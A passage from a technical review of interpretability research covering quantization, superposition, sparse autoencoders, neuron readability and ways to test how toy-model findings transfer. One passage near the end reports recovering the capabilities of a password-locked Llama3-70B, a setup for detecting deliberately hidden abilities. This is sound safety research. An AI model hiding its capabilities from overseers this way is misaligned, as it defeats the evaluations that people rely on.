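Michaud and colleagues looked for the steps directly in seven Pythia language models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion weights (excluding embeddings). They measured the loss on about 10 million tokens, which are words or parts of words. For the six smaller models, the average loss followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083. The loss on some tokens dropped abruptly at a particular size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes.

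The quantization model can explain the gradual cases if predicting one token uses several quanta. But this makes the hypothesis harder to test, since almost any smooth curve could be a sum of enough small steps. Some of the drops in the abrupt cases could be noise, because there was only one training run at each size. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They add that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

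They also tried to measure how often language models use each quantum. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those whose loss had similar gradients. Many groups corresponded to a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 expected from the scaling law.

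The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two values are compatible, but the test is weak. A slope of −1.24 implies an α of 0.24, almost three times the measured 0.083. With α = 0.24, a tenfold increase in model size would remove 42% of the reducible loss, compared with 17% for α = 0.083.

Later work partly supports the quantization model. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from percolation, a model of how random connections form clusters. However, it suggests that networks learn the subtasks gradually and in parallel, not one by one. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. It proposes an alternative in which networks start learning each skill only after learning the previous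 one, which makes the two exponents equal.

A smooth scaling law can also arise without discrete skills. Yizhou Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* attributes part of the loss to interference between features that share dimensions, and another part to errors that a transformer's layers average out. The interference falls in proportion to 1/width. In 2026, Simon and colleagues, including Michaud, still listed predicting scaling laws among the field's open problems.

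## Superposition from interchangeable features to real networks

Some explanations of scaling laws assume superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A toy model with interchangeable features illustrated the idea, and researchers then built a widely used tool for interpreting language models on it. Features of real data are neither interchangeable nor independent, and since October 2026 researchers have disputed whether superposition explains the neurons of real networks.

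### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wanted to explain why many neurons respond to several unrelated things. They trained a small network to compress a list of n features, x, into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then to recover the list:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i. Each feature is 0 with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The loss is the average of Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. In the basic version, the features are independent and all have the same S and importance. Swapping any two features changes neither the inputs' distribution nor the loss, so the task has a permutation symmetry.

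Take two features and one dimension. The network can store one feature and replace the other with its average, or it can store both in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0, then h is 0.8, and the outputs ReLU(0.8) and ReLU(−0.8) are both exactly right. Without the ReLU, the second output would be −0.8, which is why a linear network gains nothing from superposition. Errors occur only when both features are active. If each is active with probability p = 1 − S, the average losses are:

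- one feature stored: p/3 − p²/4
- both stored in opposite directions: p²/3

The second loss is smaller when p is below 4/7, and about 19 times smaller when p = 0.05. The best arrangement changes abruptly where the two curves cross. Elhage and colleagues found such changes both in calculations and in trained networks, and call them phase changes in the looser sense of the term.

With five features, two dimensions and p = 0.05, the directions form a regular pentagon. When one feature is fully active, its two neighbours receive a false signal of cos 72°, or about 0.31. The other two receive −0.81, which the ReLU removes. A small negative bias reduces the remaining false signal. Elhage and colleagues measure the share of a dimension that a feature gets by

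Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. For the pentagon the sum is 1 + 2(0.31)² + 2(0.81)², or 2.5, so each feature gets 2/5 of a dimension. In a model with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at a few fractions as sparsity varied. They included 3/4 (tetrahedra), 2/3 (triangles), 1/2 (opposite pairs) and 2/5 (pentagons). Elhage and colleagues thought this geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably in part peculiar to the toy model.

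The hidden layer h has no special axes, because rotating it leaves the outputs unchanged. To study individual neurons, the researchers trained another network, with a ReLU in its hidden layer, to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. Each neuron handled one feature when features were dense, but many handled several when features were sparse. At intermediate sparsity, the most important features tended to have their own neurons.

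### Unequal and correlated features

Elhage and colleagues also broke the permutation symmetry by changing how often one feature of the pentagon occurred. The other four features moved away from it when it became more frequent and closer to it when it became rarer. Below a certain frequency, the network stopped representing the rare feature and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs. Small differences in frequency therefore only distort the symmetric shape, but larger ones can produce a different shape.

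Correlations also affect which features share a dimension, which is a matter of chance when all features are interchangeable. When some features tended to occur together, the network gave them perpendicular directions if there was enough room. With less room it placed them close together, and with even less it merged them. Opposite directions suit features that never occur together, because the two signals would cancel whenever both features were active.

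One experiment represented three pairs of correlated features in two dimensions. When the features were very sparse, they formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became denser, each pair gradually merged into its principal component, (a + b)/√2, which is the combination of its features a and b that varies most.

### Words that occur together

These correlations were artificial. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on Wikipedia text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs.

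In the symmetric model, interference between features is noise that the network has to filter out. Interference between words that occur together can be useful, because "December" in a passage is evidence for "Christmas". In an ideal case, 12 features vary together so that two dimensions capture all their variation, with the features evenly spaced around a circle. The best linear network then gives each feature's direction a squared length of 1/6, so a sixth of each feature's reconstructed value comes from the feature itself and the rest comes from the other features. The squared lengths add up to 2, compared with about 12 if the network stores the 12 features and filters out the interference. Weight decay penalises this total, so it favours the circle.

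The number of dimensions also affects how a network arranges its features. Prieto and colleagues gave a ReLU network 12 artificial features whose correlations followed a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the network placed the features on a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposite pairs, as in the original toy model, and with 12 it made them all perpendicular to one another.

A network with 1,000 dimensions, trained on Wikipedia text, arranged the months in a circle matching the one in the data's two leading principal components. This agrees with the co-occurrence theory of Karkada and colleagues. A decoder without a ReLU recovered the months almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), but less frequent words usually needed the ReLU. In a network with 800 dimensions, 522 of the most frequent words passed a looser version of this linear test, while 4,073 were in superposition that only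 a nonlinear decoder could undo. For "Beatles", related words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained the word, and the ReLU suppressed false positives in passages that didn't.

Superposition therefore occurs in this network even when the features have realistic correlations, but the regular shapes often do not. The experiment still uses a simple autoencoder, and the researchers chose words as the features in advance, so it doesn't show which features a language model uses.

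A circle like the one for months can also form for a different reason, without superposition. In modular addition, each pair of numbers appears only once, so the numbers have no correlations for the network to exploit. The network needs sines and cosines to do the calculation. When Prieto and colleagues removed only the sine and cosine directions from the embeddings, accuracy fell to 3%, in line with the ablations by Nanda and colleagues.

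### From the hypothesis to sparse autoencoders

If features overlap inside a network, researchers can try to separate them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's internal state h from a longer list f, most of whose entries are zero. A simple version computes f = ReLU(Ah + c), rebuilds the state as Bf + d, and minimises

‖h − (Bf + d)‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

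The last term penalises active entries, so each state becomes a sum of a few columns of B. Researchers treat these columns as candidate features and label them from the texts that activate them. Anthropic researchers found many recognisable features when they applied the method to a one-layer language model in 2023 and to Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model, in 2024. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) regard the path from hypothesis to toy experiment to practical tool as an attractive model for the field.

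Recognisable features show that a sparse autoencoder can be useful, but they are weak evidence that superposition explains the network. The training penalty makes the features sparse whether or not the network uses them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) includes sparse autoencoders among the methods that can give plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. One possible reason is that the text already has a sparse structure, which random weights largely preserve. The features also depend on the autoencoder's size. Greenspan and colleagues note that a larger one may split a single "scientist" feature into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer.

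The reconstructions can also lose a lot of information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the effect of replacing a language model's internal state at one layer with the reconstruction from one of the best autoencoders of the time. The model then usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The exact ratio is uncertain because the estimate relies on extrapolated scaling curves.

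*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) questions the assumption that features are directions. In the toy model, lengthening a feature's vector makes the feature more intense but doesn't change which feature it is. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt searched for a vector with this property, so the result shows that language models can respond to directions this way, but not how often they do in ordinary use.

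### The dispute over InceptionV1

Much of the early evidence for superposition came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. One of its neurons, 4e:55, seemed to respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Elsewhere, the network seemed to spread a car feature across several dog neurons. Nick Cammarata, who helped publish the second case in 2020, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread both.

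The researchers had relied partly on generated images that activate a neuron as strongly as possible. In *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a press account of the essay, 高 (2026) explains that this method tended to add whiskers and fur because the training set contains so many animals. Cammarata's team generated images that activate the network more like real photographs do, and also looked for what suppresses each neuron. They concluded that 4e:55 detects V shapes, such as fox faces, flames and the fronts of cars, and that round shapes suppress it. The supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, which helps the network recognise both cars and dogs. Cammarata also found that no later neuron uses the combination as a hidden car feature.

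People can often find a common property once they have seen a neuron's examples, so new labels alone are limited evidence. Cammarata's retraining experiments are more informative. Early researchers had found almost no easily interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata improved the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, without changing the model's size or training data, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories. For example, one neuron covered many kinds of car.

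Cammarata also cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. According to 高, all ten neurons were interpretable, and a single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. If a crowded layer packed unrelated features together, at least some of these neurons should have responded to a mixture of them.

This is good evidence against arbitrary packing in that layer, but weaker evidence against the toy model as a whole. The symmetric version predicts arbitrary packing because nothing in it favors one pair of features over another. The version with correlated features also merges related features when it lacks the capacity to represent them separately. Superposition in the toy model also requires sparse features, and curves are common in photographs. Messy neurons in the old architecture could therefore have had another cause,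 as Cammarata argues, and rarer features could still be in superposition elsewhere.

### Neurons in language models

Many features of language, such as the name of a little-known person, are extremely rare, so superposition should be more likely in language models. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata's preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, are far higher. When the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activity are counted separately, about 90% of these sides have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and researchers don't yet understand 2% to 4%.

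Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually extends its role to related inputs. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how much weak activity researchers include, and Cammarata treats them as a rough guide.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, applies stricter tests to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token only to selected groups of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons, which another model used to distinguish passages where a neuron would fire from random text, with 95% accuracy. Predicting new activity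 is better evidence than labelling known examples, but random text is an easy comparison. Tigges and colleagues also found that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

In a critical reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models, keeping just enough neurons to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of models that are not mixture-of-experts. In the model that Tigges and colleagues used, the required share was 12% when inneratom-ai included neurons that are active for every token, which the original figure had left out.

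Some of the neurons' apparent clarity may come from how mixture-of-experts models sort tokens. In two such models, neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the model's own sorting. But inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on the Goodfire model or tested the claim that 90% of neuron sides have one main function. Even if every neuron were readable, a prediction that depends on hundreds of thousands of them would be hard to explain in full.

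testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different concern. Interpretability is meant to help people anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations, including in future models. A description that works on ordinary text may not be reliable there.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found support for Cammarata's view by examining what neurons add to a model's internal state. A neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activity. If it served two unrelated concepts, it would tend to add both every time. They found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it raises the score of "John".

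Neurons are also useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that steering models with neurons works about as well as steering with trained methods, although neurons usually detect harmful text less accurately than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So the usefulness of sparse autoencoders doesn't show that researchers must untangle neurons before using them.

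### Neurons and the residual stream

Superposition may occur in one part of a language model but not in another. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, the internal state that every layer reads and adds to, but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do.

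The basic version of the toy model has no hidden neurons, and Elhage and colleagues compare its hidden layer to the residual stream. Readable neurons are therefore evidence mainly against the version with hidden neurons. They don't show whether the residual stream holds more features than it has dimensions.

If ordinary networks use superposition, some connections between their features should be accidental. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studied such connections in small artificial networks. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) extended the work to a one-layer transformer, measuring how strongly each connection affects the output and whether it improves the predictions. An accidental connection should be useless or harmful, even if its weight is large. But the methods used to identify the features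 assume superposition, so this isn't an independent test of the hypothesis.

The different parts of the toy model have fared differently:

| Toy result | Standing beyond the toy model |
|---|---|
| A network can store more features than it has dimensions | Confirmed in autoencoders trained on real word data. Plausible for the residual stream of language models |
| Features form pentagons and other regular shapes | Revised. Correlated words form clusters and circles, and the shape depends on the available room |
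| The best arrangement changes abruptly with sparsity | Established in small artificial networks. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition itself to generalise more reliably than its detailed geometry |
| Crowded neurons combine unrelated features | Contested. Cammarata's retrained image networks and recent studies of language models suggest it is less common than researchers had believed |

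## How transfer could be tested

To learn which results still hold when a symmetry is broken, physicists added a specific perturbation to a symmetric model and followed its effect as the system grew. Researchers could do the same with networks that learn modular addition. They would weaken one symmetry in small steps and repeat the measurements for several values of the modulus p. Parts of this test already exist for the addition rule, but the tests described below for the inputs and the network are proposals.

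### Weakening the rule

The simplest quantity to vary is ε, the share of entries in the addition table that researchers replace at random. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) ran a very similar experiment in *To grok or not to grok*. They replaced up to 90% of the training answers for addition modulo 97 with random ones and scored unseen pairs by the original rule. In one setting, the network trained on half the table, with 35% of the training answers replaced. Without weight decay, it memorised the wrong answers and still got nearly all unseen pairs right. With enough weight decay, it ignored the wrong answers and gave the true sums even for the pairs whose answers had been replaced.

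The network without weight decay used different neurons for the two jobs. Removing the neurons whose weights least resembled a single wave lowered accuracy on the wrong answers but not on the rest. Removing the most wave-like neurons first had the opposite effect. The Fourier mechanism can therefore survive many random errors in the training data. But Doshi and colleagues did not test whether it can handle a less symmetric rule.

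If the replaced entries were part of the rule, accuracy on unseen pairs couldn't rise much above 1 − ε even if the waves worked perfectly, because no network could predict random entries it hadn't seen. A researcher who tracked only accuracy would mistake this limit for a failure of the mechanism.

A smooth distortion would avoid the problem. The rule could be

answer = a + b + round(A × g(a, b)), modulo p

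where g is a smooth function between −1 and 1 that mixes both inputs, and A is the dial. With A = 3, the answer is never more than three steps from the sum, and a network could learn the correction from nearby examples. For p = 113, three steps turn the answer by about 10° on the circle of frequency 1, but by 334° on the circle of frequency 35, which the main network of Nanda and colleagues used. A network that kept using waves would therefore have a reason to prefer low frequencies, which the exact table doesn't give it.

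In *Grokking Finite-Dimensional Algebra*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2026) changed a rule in larger steps. Their basic task is multiplying complex numbers whose real and imaginary parts are numbers modulo 7. Eight coefficients define all the products, and changing one, for instance by replacing i² = −1 with i² = 1, could greatly lengthen or shorten the grokking delay. They also compared rules with different algebraic properties. Networks generalised soonest on associative rules with no identity element (an element that acts like the number 1). They took about as long on associative rules with an identity as on rules that were neither associative nor commutative.

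More algebraic structure therefore doesn't always make a rule easier. But all these rules obey (u + v) × w = u × w + v × w, so none of them is generic.

### Controls

Renaming the numbers can make an addition table look random without breaking its group structure. In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) relabelled the table for addition modulo 97 in ten random ways. One relabelled table had 9,118 terms when written as a polynomial, compared with two for the original, x + y. All 30 networks trained on these tables fitted the training entries and later generalised, with a median final accuracy of 100%.

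Gu and colleagues also proved that relabelling makes no difference to the smallest-weight networks that fit the training entries, provided each input has its own embedding table. Transformers usually share one embedding table between the inputs, so renaming only one input may matter. For example, subtraction is addition with b renamed −b. The transformers in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* needed to train on about 47% of the entries to learn subtraction and 41% to learn addition, but this gap is no larger than the spread in the estimates.

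To check that an alteration removes the group structure, researchers could use the quadrangle criterion, which *Learning Algebraic Structures* (2019) describes. In an addition table, any two rows and two columns cross at four entries that form a rectangle. Any three of these entries determine the fourth, because both diagonals have the same sum modulo p. The criterion extends this to tables with any labels by requiring that two rectangles that match at three corners also match at the fourth. If researchers alter a share ε of the entries, about (1 − ε)⁴ of the rectangles remain intact, or 66% when ε = 0.1. The share of intact rectangles would measure the remaining structure whatever the labels.

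The criterion applies to Latin squares, tables where every answer appears exactly once in each row and column. Every group table is a Latin square, but most large Latin squares are not group tables. Two useful controls are therefore a Latin square that doesn't come from a group and a completely random table, which a network can only memorise.

In 24 runs on random Latin squares of size 97, Gu and colleagues found that networks fitted the training entries but got less than 0.14% of the others right, compared with 1% for guessing. Scores below chance are possible because an answer already seen in the same row or column is always wrong.

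This failure doesn't show that networks need a group. Gu and colleagues proved by counting that there are too many Latin squares for the known entries to determine the rest. By their bound, any method that sees 30% of a random 97 × 97 Latin square has practically no chance of getting more than 85% of the remaining entries right.

A more informative control uses a learnable rule without group structure. Gu and colleagues came close by splitting each of 64 symbols into two parts. The first parts followed a group rule, and the second a small random Latin square. The table compares one such rule with several groups. Each network trained on 30% of the entries for its rule.

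| Rule for 64 symbols | Runs with a delayed rise in accuracy | Median final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Six separate additions modulo 2 | 6 of 6 | 100% |
| Addition modulo 64 | 6 of 6 | 94.9% |
| Two separate additions modulo 8 | 6 of 6 | 94.1% |
| Combining rotations and reflections of a 32-sided polygon | 6 of 6 | 87.0% |
| Addition modulo 8 and a random 8 × 8 Latin square | 4 of 6 | 23.1% |

Networks often learned the symmetric part of a mixed rule first. When the rule combined addition modulo 2 with a random 32 × 32 Latin square, they got the modulo-2 part right more than 98% of the time, but their complete answers were no better than chance. With three additions modulo 2 and a random 8 × 8 Latin square, median accuracy on complete answers was 1.7% when networks trained on 20% of the examples, 88.2% at 30% and 98.5% at 40%. These results suggest that partial symmetry gives partial generalisation.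 We can't tell from accuracy alone whether the networks used waves for the symmetric part.

Another of their theorems suggests why symmetry helps. For addition and every other commutative group, the smallest-weight networks that fit the training entries get nearly all the others right once the table is large enough. The proof has two steps:

1. It builds a network from waves that computes the whole table with small weights.
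2. It shows that any network with similarly small weights that fits a random sample of the entries is unlikely to be wrong about many of the rest.

Only the first step of this proof uses the group. Symmetry matters there because it makes a small-weight solution possible, so a distorted table with such a solution might be just as learnable. However, trained networks don't necessarily reach the smallest possible weights.

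### Weakening the symmetry of the inputs and the network

Researchers could change only the inputs by keeping the addition table and making some numbers more common than others. They could rank the numbers at random and show the number of rank r with a frequency proportional to 1/r^s. At s = 0, all numbers are equally common. At s = 1 and p = 113, the most common number appears 113 times as often as the rarest, a spread similar to that of words in text. The set of training pairs should stay the same for every value of s, or the network would also see fewer different pairs. Random shifts in the inputs can largely remove the plateau in sparse parity, so the delay here might change even if the final mechanism did not.

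The symmetry of a standard network is less visible. Every number starts with random features from the same distribution, so training has no built-in reason to treat 15 and 25 as similar. Researchers could mix these features with a code for decimal digits and vary the proportion of digit code. If the same frequencies began to recur across random starts as that proportion rose, this would support the idea that base-10 notation explains the recurring periods in language models.

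### What to measure

At each setting, researchers would need to know whether the network still concentrates on a few frequencies, whether it depends on them, and when it generalises. Doshi and colleagues measure concentration with the inverse participation ratio. If the Fourier components of a neuron's weights have sizes u₁, u₂ and so on, the ratio is

Σ uₖ⁴ / (Σ uₖ²)²

The measure is 1 if a single component accounts for all the weights, and 1/m if m components are equally large. But it depends on the order of the numbers, so a relabelled table would appear to have no waves even though the network worked exactly as before.

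*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* avoids this problem by measuring how much the network's internal states vary along the five directions in which they vary most, compared with all the other directions. The measure works for any labelling, but it can't distinguish waves from other simple patterns.

To test whether a network depends on its strongest frequencies, researchers could remove them and record how much the loss rises. Removing the same number of random directions would provide a baseline, which is needed because performance on a distorted task may be more fragile in general.

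To measure timing, researchers could record when accuracy on unseen pairs reaches half its final value and how long it takes to rise from 10% to 90% of that value. They would need many runs at each setting, because in the relabelled addition tables, about 93% of the variation in timing came from the random seed used in training.

The measure of symmetry violations that Hwang and Park use could show whether a network trained on a distorted table still follows a symmetry that the rule no longer has. Doshi and colleagues' networks did something similar when they gave the correct sums for pairs that were labeled with wrong answers in training.

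### Distinguishing a transition from a steep curve

Physicists use finite-size scaling to decide whether a steep curve is a true transition. Suppose an order parameter m rises as the training share f passes a threshold f_c. If the transition is continuous, theory predicts that

m(f, p) = p^(−β/ν) × F((f − f_c) × p^(1/ν))

where F is the same function for every p. A change in p therefore only stretches or shrinks the axes. Plotting m × p^(β/ν) against (f − f_c) × p^(1/ν) should put the results for all sizes on one curve, which physicists call data collapse. If ν = 1, quadrupling p makes the transition four times narrower. A curve that is merely steep has about the same width however large p becomes.

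Researchers can adjust f_c and two exponents to improve a collapse, so a good match isn't conclusive. The Binder cumulant provides a check that doesn't require the exponents:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

The brackets stand for averages over many runs. At f = f_c, the factor p^(−β/ν) appears to the fourth power in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The curves of U for different sizes should therefore cross at the same training share.

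*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* applied this check to 13 primes from 53 to 251, with 50 runs at each setting. The curves crossed near a training share of 0.39. A finer test with primes up to 397 put the crossing near 0.42 and reduced the spread of the crossings from 0.057 to 0.019. But the largest prime was less than eight times the smallest, and attempts at data collapse were unreliable over this range.

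*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) studies bursts in the training gradient, called avalanches, in networks of eight sizes. It plots the share of avalanches larger than s against s/N^D, where N is the network size, and reports a collapse, with a single exponent D bringing the eight curves close together. At each network size, avalanche sizes span less than a factor of about 30, which makes a collapse easier to obtain than over a wider range. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* adds networks that never grok as a control. Their values of D separated from those of the other networks 100 to 200 passes through the data before the others generalised.

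### What would count as survival

With a dial, researchers could also test how the effect of the lost symmetry changes with size. By analogy with physics, the effect might depend on ε × p^y. It would then grow with p if y is positive (a "relevant" perturbation) and shrink if y is negative (an "irrelevant" one). If y = 1, quadrupling p would have the same effect as quadrupling ε.

The outcomes could then have the following definitions:

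| Outcome | What happens at a fixed dial setting as p grows |
|---|---|
| Survival | The measurement stays at its value for the symmetric task, or returns to it |
| Gradual decay | The measurement settles at an intermediate value, which changes smoothly with the dial |
| Immediate loss | The measurement approaches its value in the controls, however small the setting |

Testing at a single value of p can be misleading, because a small system may hardly respond to a perturbation that would dominate a large one. Researchers would also need to know how much the measurements vary without any perturbation. Donoho and Tanner measured this by comparing Gaussian matrices with other Gaussian matrices.

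A test could give different results for the phenomenon, the mechanism and the numbers. For example, a network might still learn waves but no longer generalise late, or it might still generalise late but with different exponents.

### From toy tasks towards real data

Distorted addition tables are still far from natural data. Researchers can narrow the gap by altering natural data, as Karkada and colleagues did when they removed the co-occurrences between months, or by building artificial data with some of the same statistical structure. PrincInt, a research organisation formerly called PIBBSS, is taking the second approach in PIRAMID, an interpretability programme based on statistical physics that it announced in July 2026.

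The artificial data consists of percolation clusters, whose sizes follow a power law at a critical density of connections. PIRAMID places these clusters in a high-dimensional space and divides each into a hierarchy of groups, which determine the answers a network must predict. The data has statistical regularities like those of natural data, but individual samples have no exact symmetry. Researchers know the hidden groups, so they can check whether a network represents them.

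In an early test, linear probes recovered the hidden variables better from a network's internal state than from its raw input, though the advantage was smaller for larger groups. The team plans to intervene on these representations and to test whether training on the artificial data helps networks learn natural data. The training experiment would directly test whether the artificial data resembles natural data in ways that matter for learning.

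PIRAMID also applied one method of analysis to both toy and language models. The method compares how different examples would change a network's weights and finds the main patterns in these changes. In networks trained on modular addition, the patterns matched the Fourier features, and removing the corresponding directions from the weights reduced accuracy much more than removing random ones. In Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, the patterns matched grammatical features better than those found by a standard analysis of the model's internal states. A method of analysis can therefore transfer even if the mechanism it finds in the toy model does not.

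### Renormalization and scale-aware interpretability

PIRAMID's researchers describe their methods as scale-aware because a network's structure may be visible at one level of detail but not at another. Greenspan and colleagues propose using renormalization to track how features combine across scales and to limit the error from ignoring small details. To test transfer, researchers would try to calculate which differences between a toy model and an ordinary network fade at larger scales.

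*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* tries a version of this on modular addition. Neurons have no natural positions, so it first arranges 500 of them in a line, with strongly interacting neurons close together. It then merges neighbouring pairs into 250 blocks and measures how two average interaction strengths change. Repeating this for 65 combinations of training time and weight decay gives a map from the original strengths to the new ones.

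The arrangement is only weakly local, since the closest pairs interact 2.1 times as strongly as the most distant ones. Both independent perturbations in the map grow in size by a factor of about 1.6. The map therefore contains no irrelevant perturbation, so researchers can't yet use it to identify details that fade. To test transfer, they would have to include a perturbation that breaks the task's symmetry and measure whether that perturbation grows.

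### AlgZoo

*AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) introduces a collection of very small networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, for testing how completely researchers can understand them. The collection comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand a network with 32 parameters, but not the next one they studied closely, which has 432.

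The 432-parameter network takes ten numbers and outputs the position of the second largest. The task is symmetric, because reordering the numbers moves the answer in a known way. But the network processes the numbers one at a time, so its design doesn't share this symmetry. AlgZoo shows that a symmetric task needn't produce a network that is easy to explain, though it doesn't separate the effect of the mismatch between task and design from the effect of size.

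ARC judges an explanation by whether it can be used to predict a network's accuracy from the weights, without running the network on sample inputs. ARC compares this prediction with an estimate from random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. For a network that is right 95% of the time, 10,000 random samples typically give an error of about 0.2 percentage points. Hilton would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on most of the larger AlgZoo networks. Meeting ARC's definition of full understanding would be harder still. ARC's standard is much stricter than an ablation test, so a mechanism that passes the tests of Nanda and colleagues could still be an incomplete explanation.

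### Conditions for a general claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability findings often fail to generalise because the evidence answers a different question from the one in the claim. They want researchers to state three things:

- **The estimand:** the exact quantity they want to know, such as how much the loss rises when they delete five frequencies.
- **The intervention class:** the changes to the network that the claim covers, such as setting those frequencies to zero.
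- **The equivalence class:** the explanations that the evidence can't tell apart.

Their main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. Internal activity that predicts refusal may not cause it. If changing that activity changes how often the model refuses, then the activity has a causal effect on refusal for the prompts tested. It still may not be the only mechanism, and it may not work against a new kind of attack.

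The dispute over permutations shows why the equivalence class matters, since removing the standard representation damages both matrix circuits and coset circuits. If a later study found the same damage on a less symmetric task, that wouldn't show that either mechanism had carried over. To support a claim of transfer, researchers would need an intervention that should affect the two kinds of circuit differently.

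Joshi and colleagues accept that methods can be useful without such guarantees, for example when researchers steer a model towards refusal. They argue that causal assumptions help predict when these methods will keep working under new conditions. However, the assumptions may be false, and some are hard to test in a language model because nobody knows its true concepts in advance.

### The ambitious and pragmatic approaches

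Interpretability researchers disagree about whether it is worth trying to understand small networks this thoroughly. Supporters of the "ambitious" approach want to reverse-engineer networks as completely as possible. Hilton argues that they have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models and too much into partly understanding very complex ones. Hilton expects that researchers will need to be able to easily understand a model with a few hundred parameters before they can understand one with billions.

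PrincInt also favors the ambitious approach because future models may have different architectures or keep learning after release, which could break methods that depend on the details of current models. General principles of learning would be more likely to transfer. PrincInt treats full reverse engineering as a useful target, but does not consider it necessary or sufficient for alignment.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has instead adopted a "pragmatic" approach. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, researchers choose a measurable task that stands in for their real goal and improve their methods' performance on it, whether or not the methods explain the model's behaviour. This gives them regular feedback on whether their work is useful. On this view, a finding from modular addition is valuable if it helps with such a task, not simply because it explains a toy network in detail.

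The two approaches overlap in practice. PIRAMID has ambitious aims but also tests its tools on practical problems. In one test, its researchers used fewer than 64 prompts to recover 85% of the performance that a version of Llama3-70B showed only when given a password. This result doesn't show whether the method would work on a model whose abilities were hidden in another way.

Varying the symmetry also takes little computing power compared with research on large models. Doshi and colleagues tested 323 combinations of the share of data used for training and the share of wrong answers in it, at several strengths of two training methods that discourage memorising. This took 72 hours on a single graphics card. Tests across many values of p would take more computing time. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, each setting with 50 runs took about two to four hours on a data-centre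 chip.
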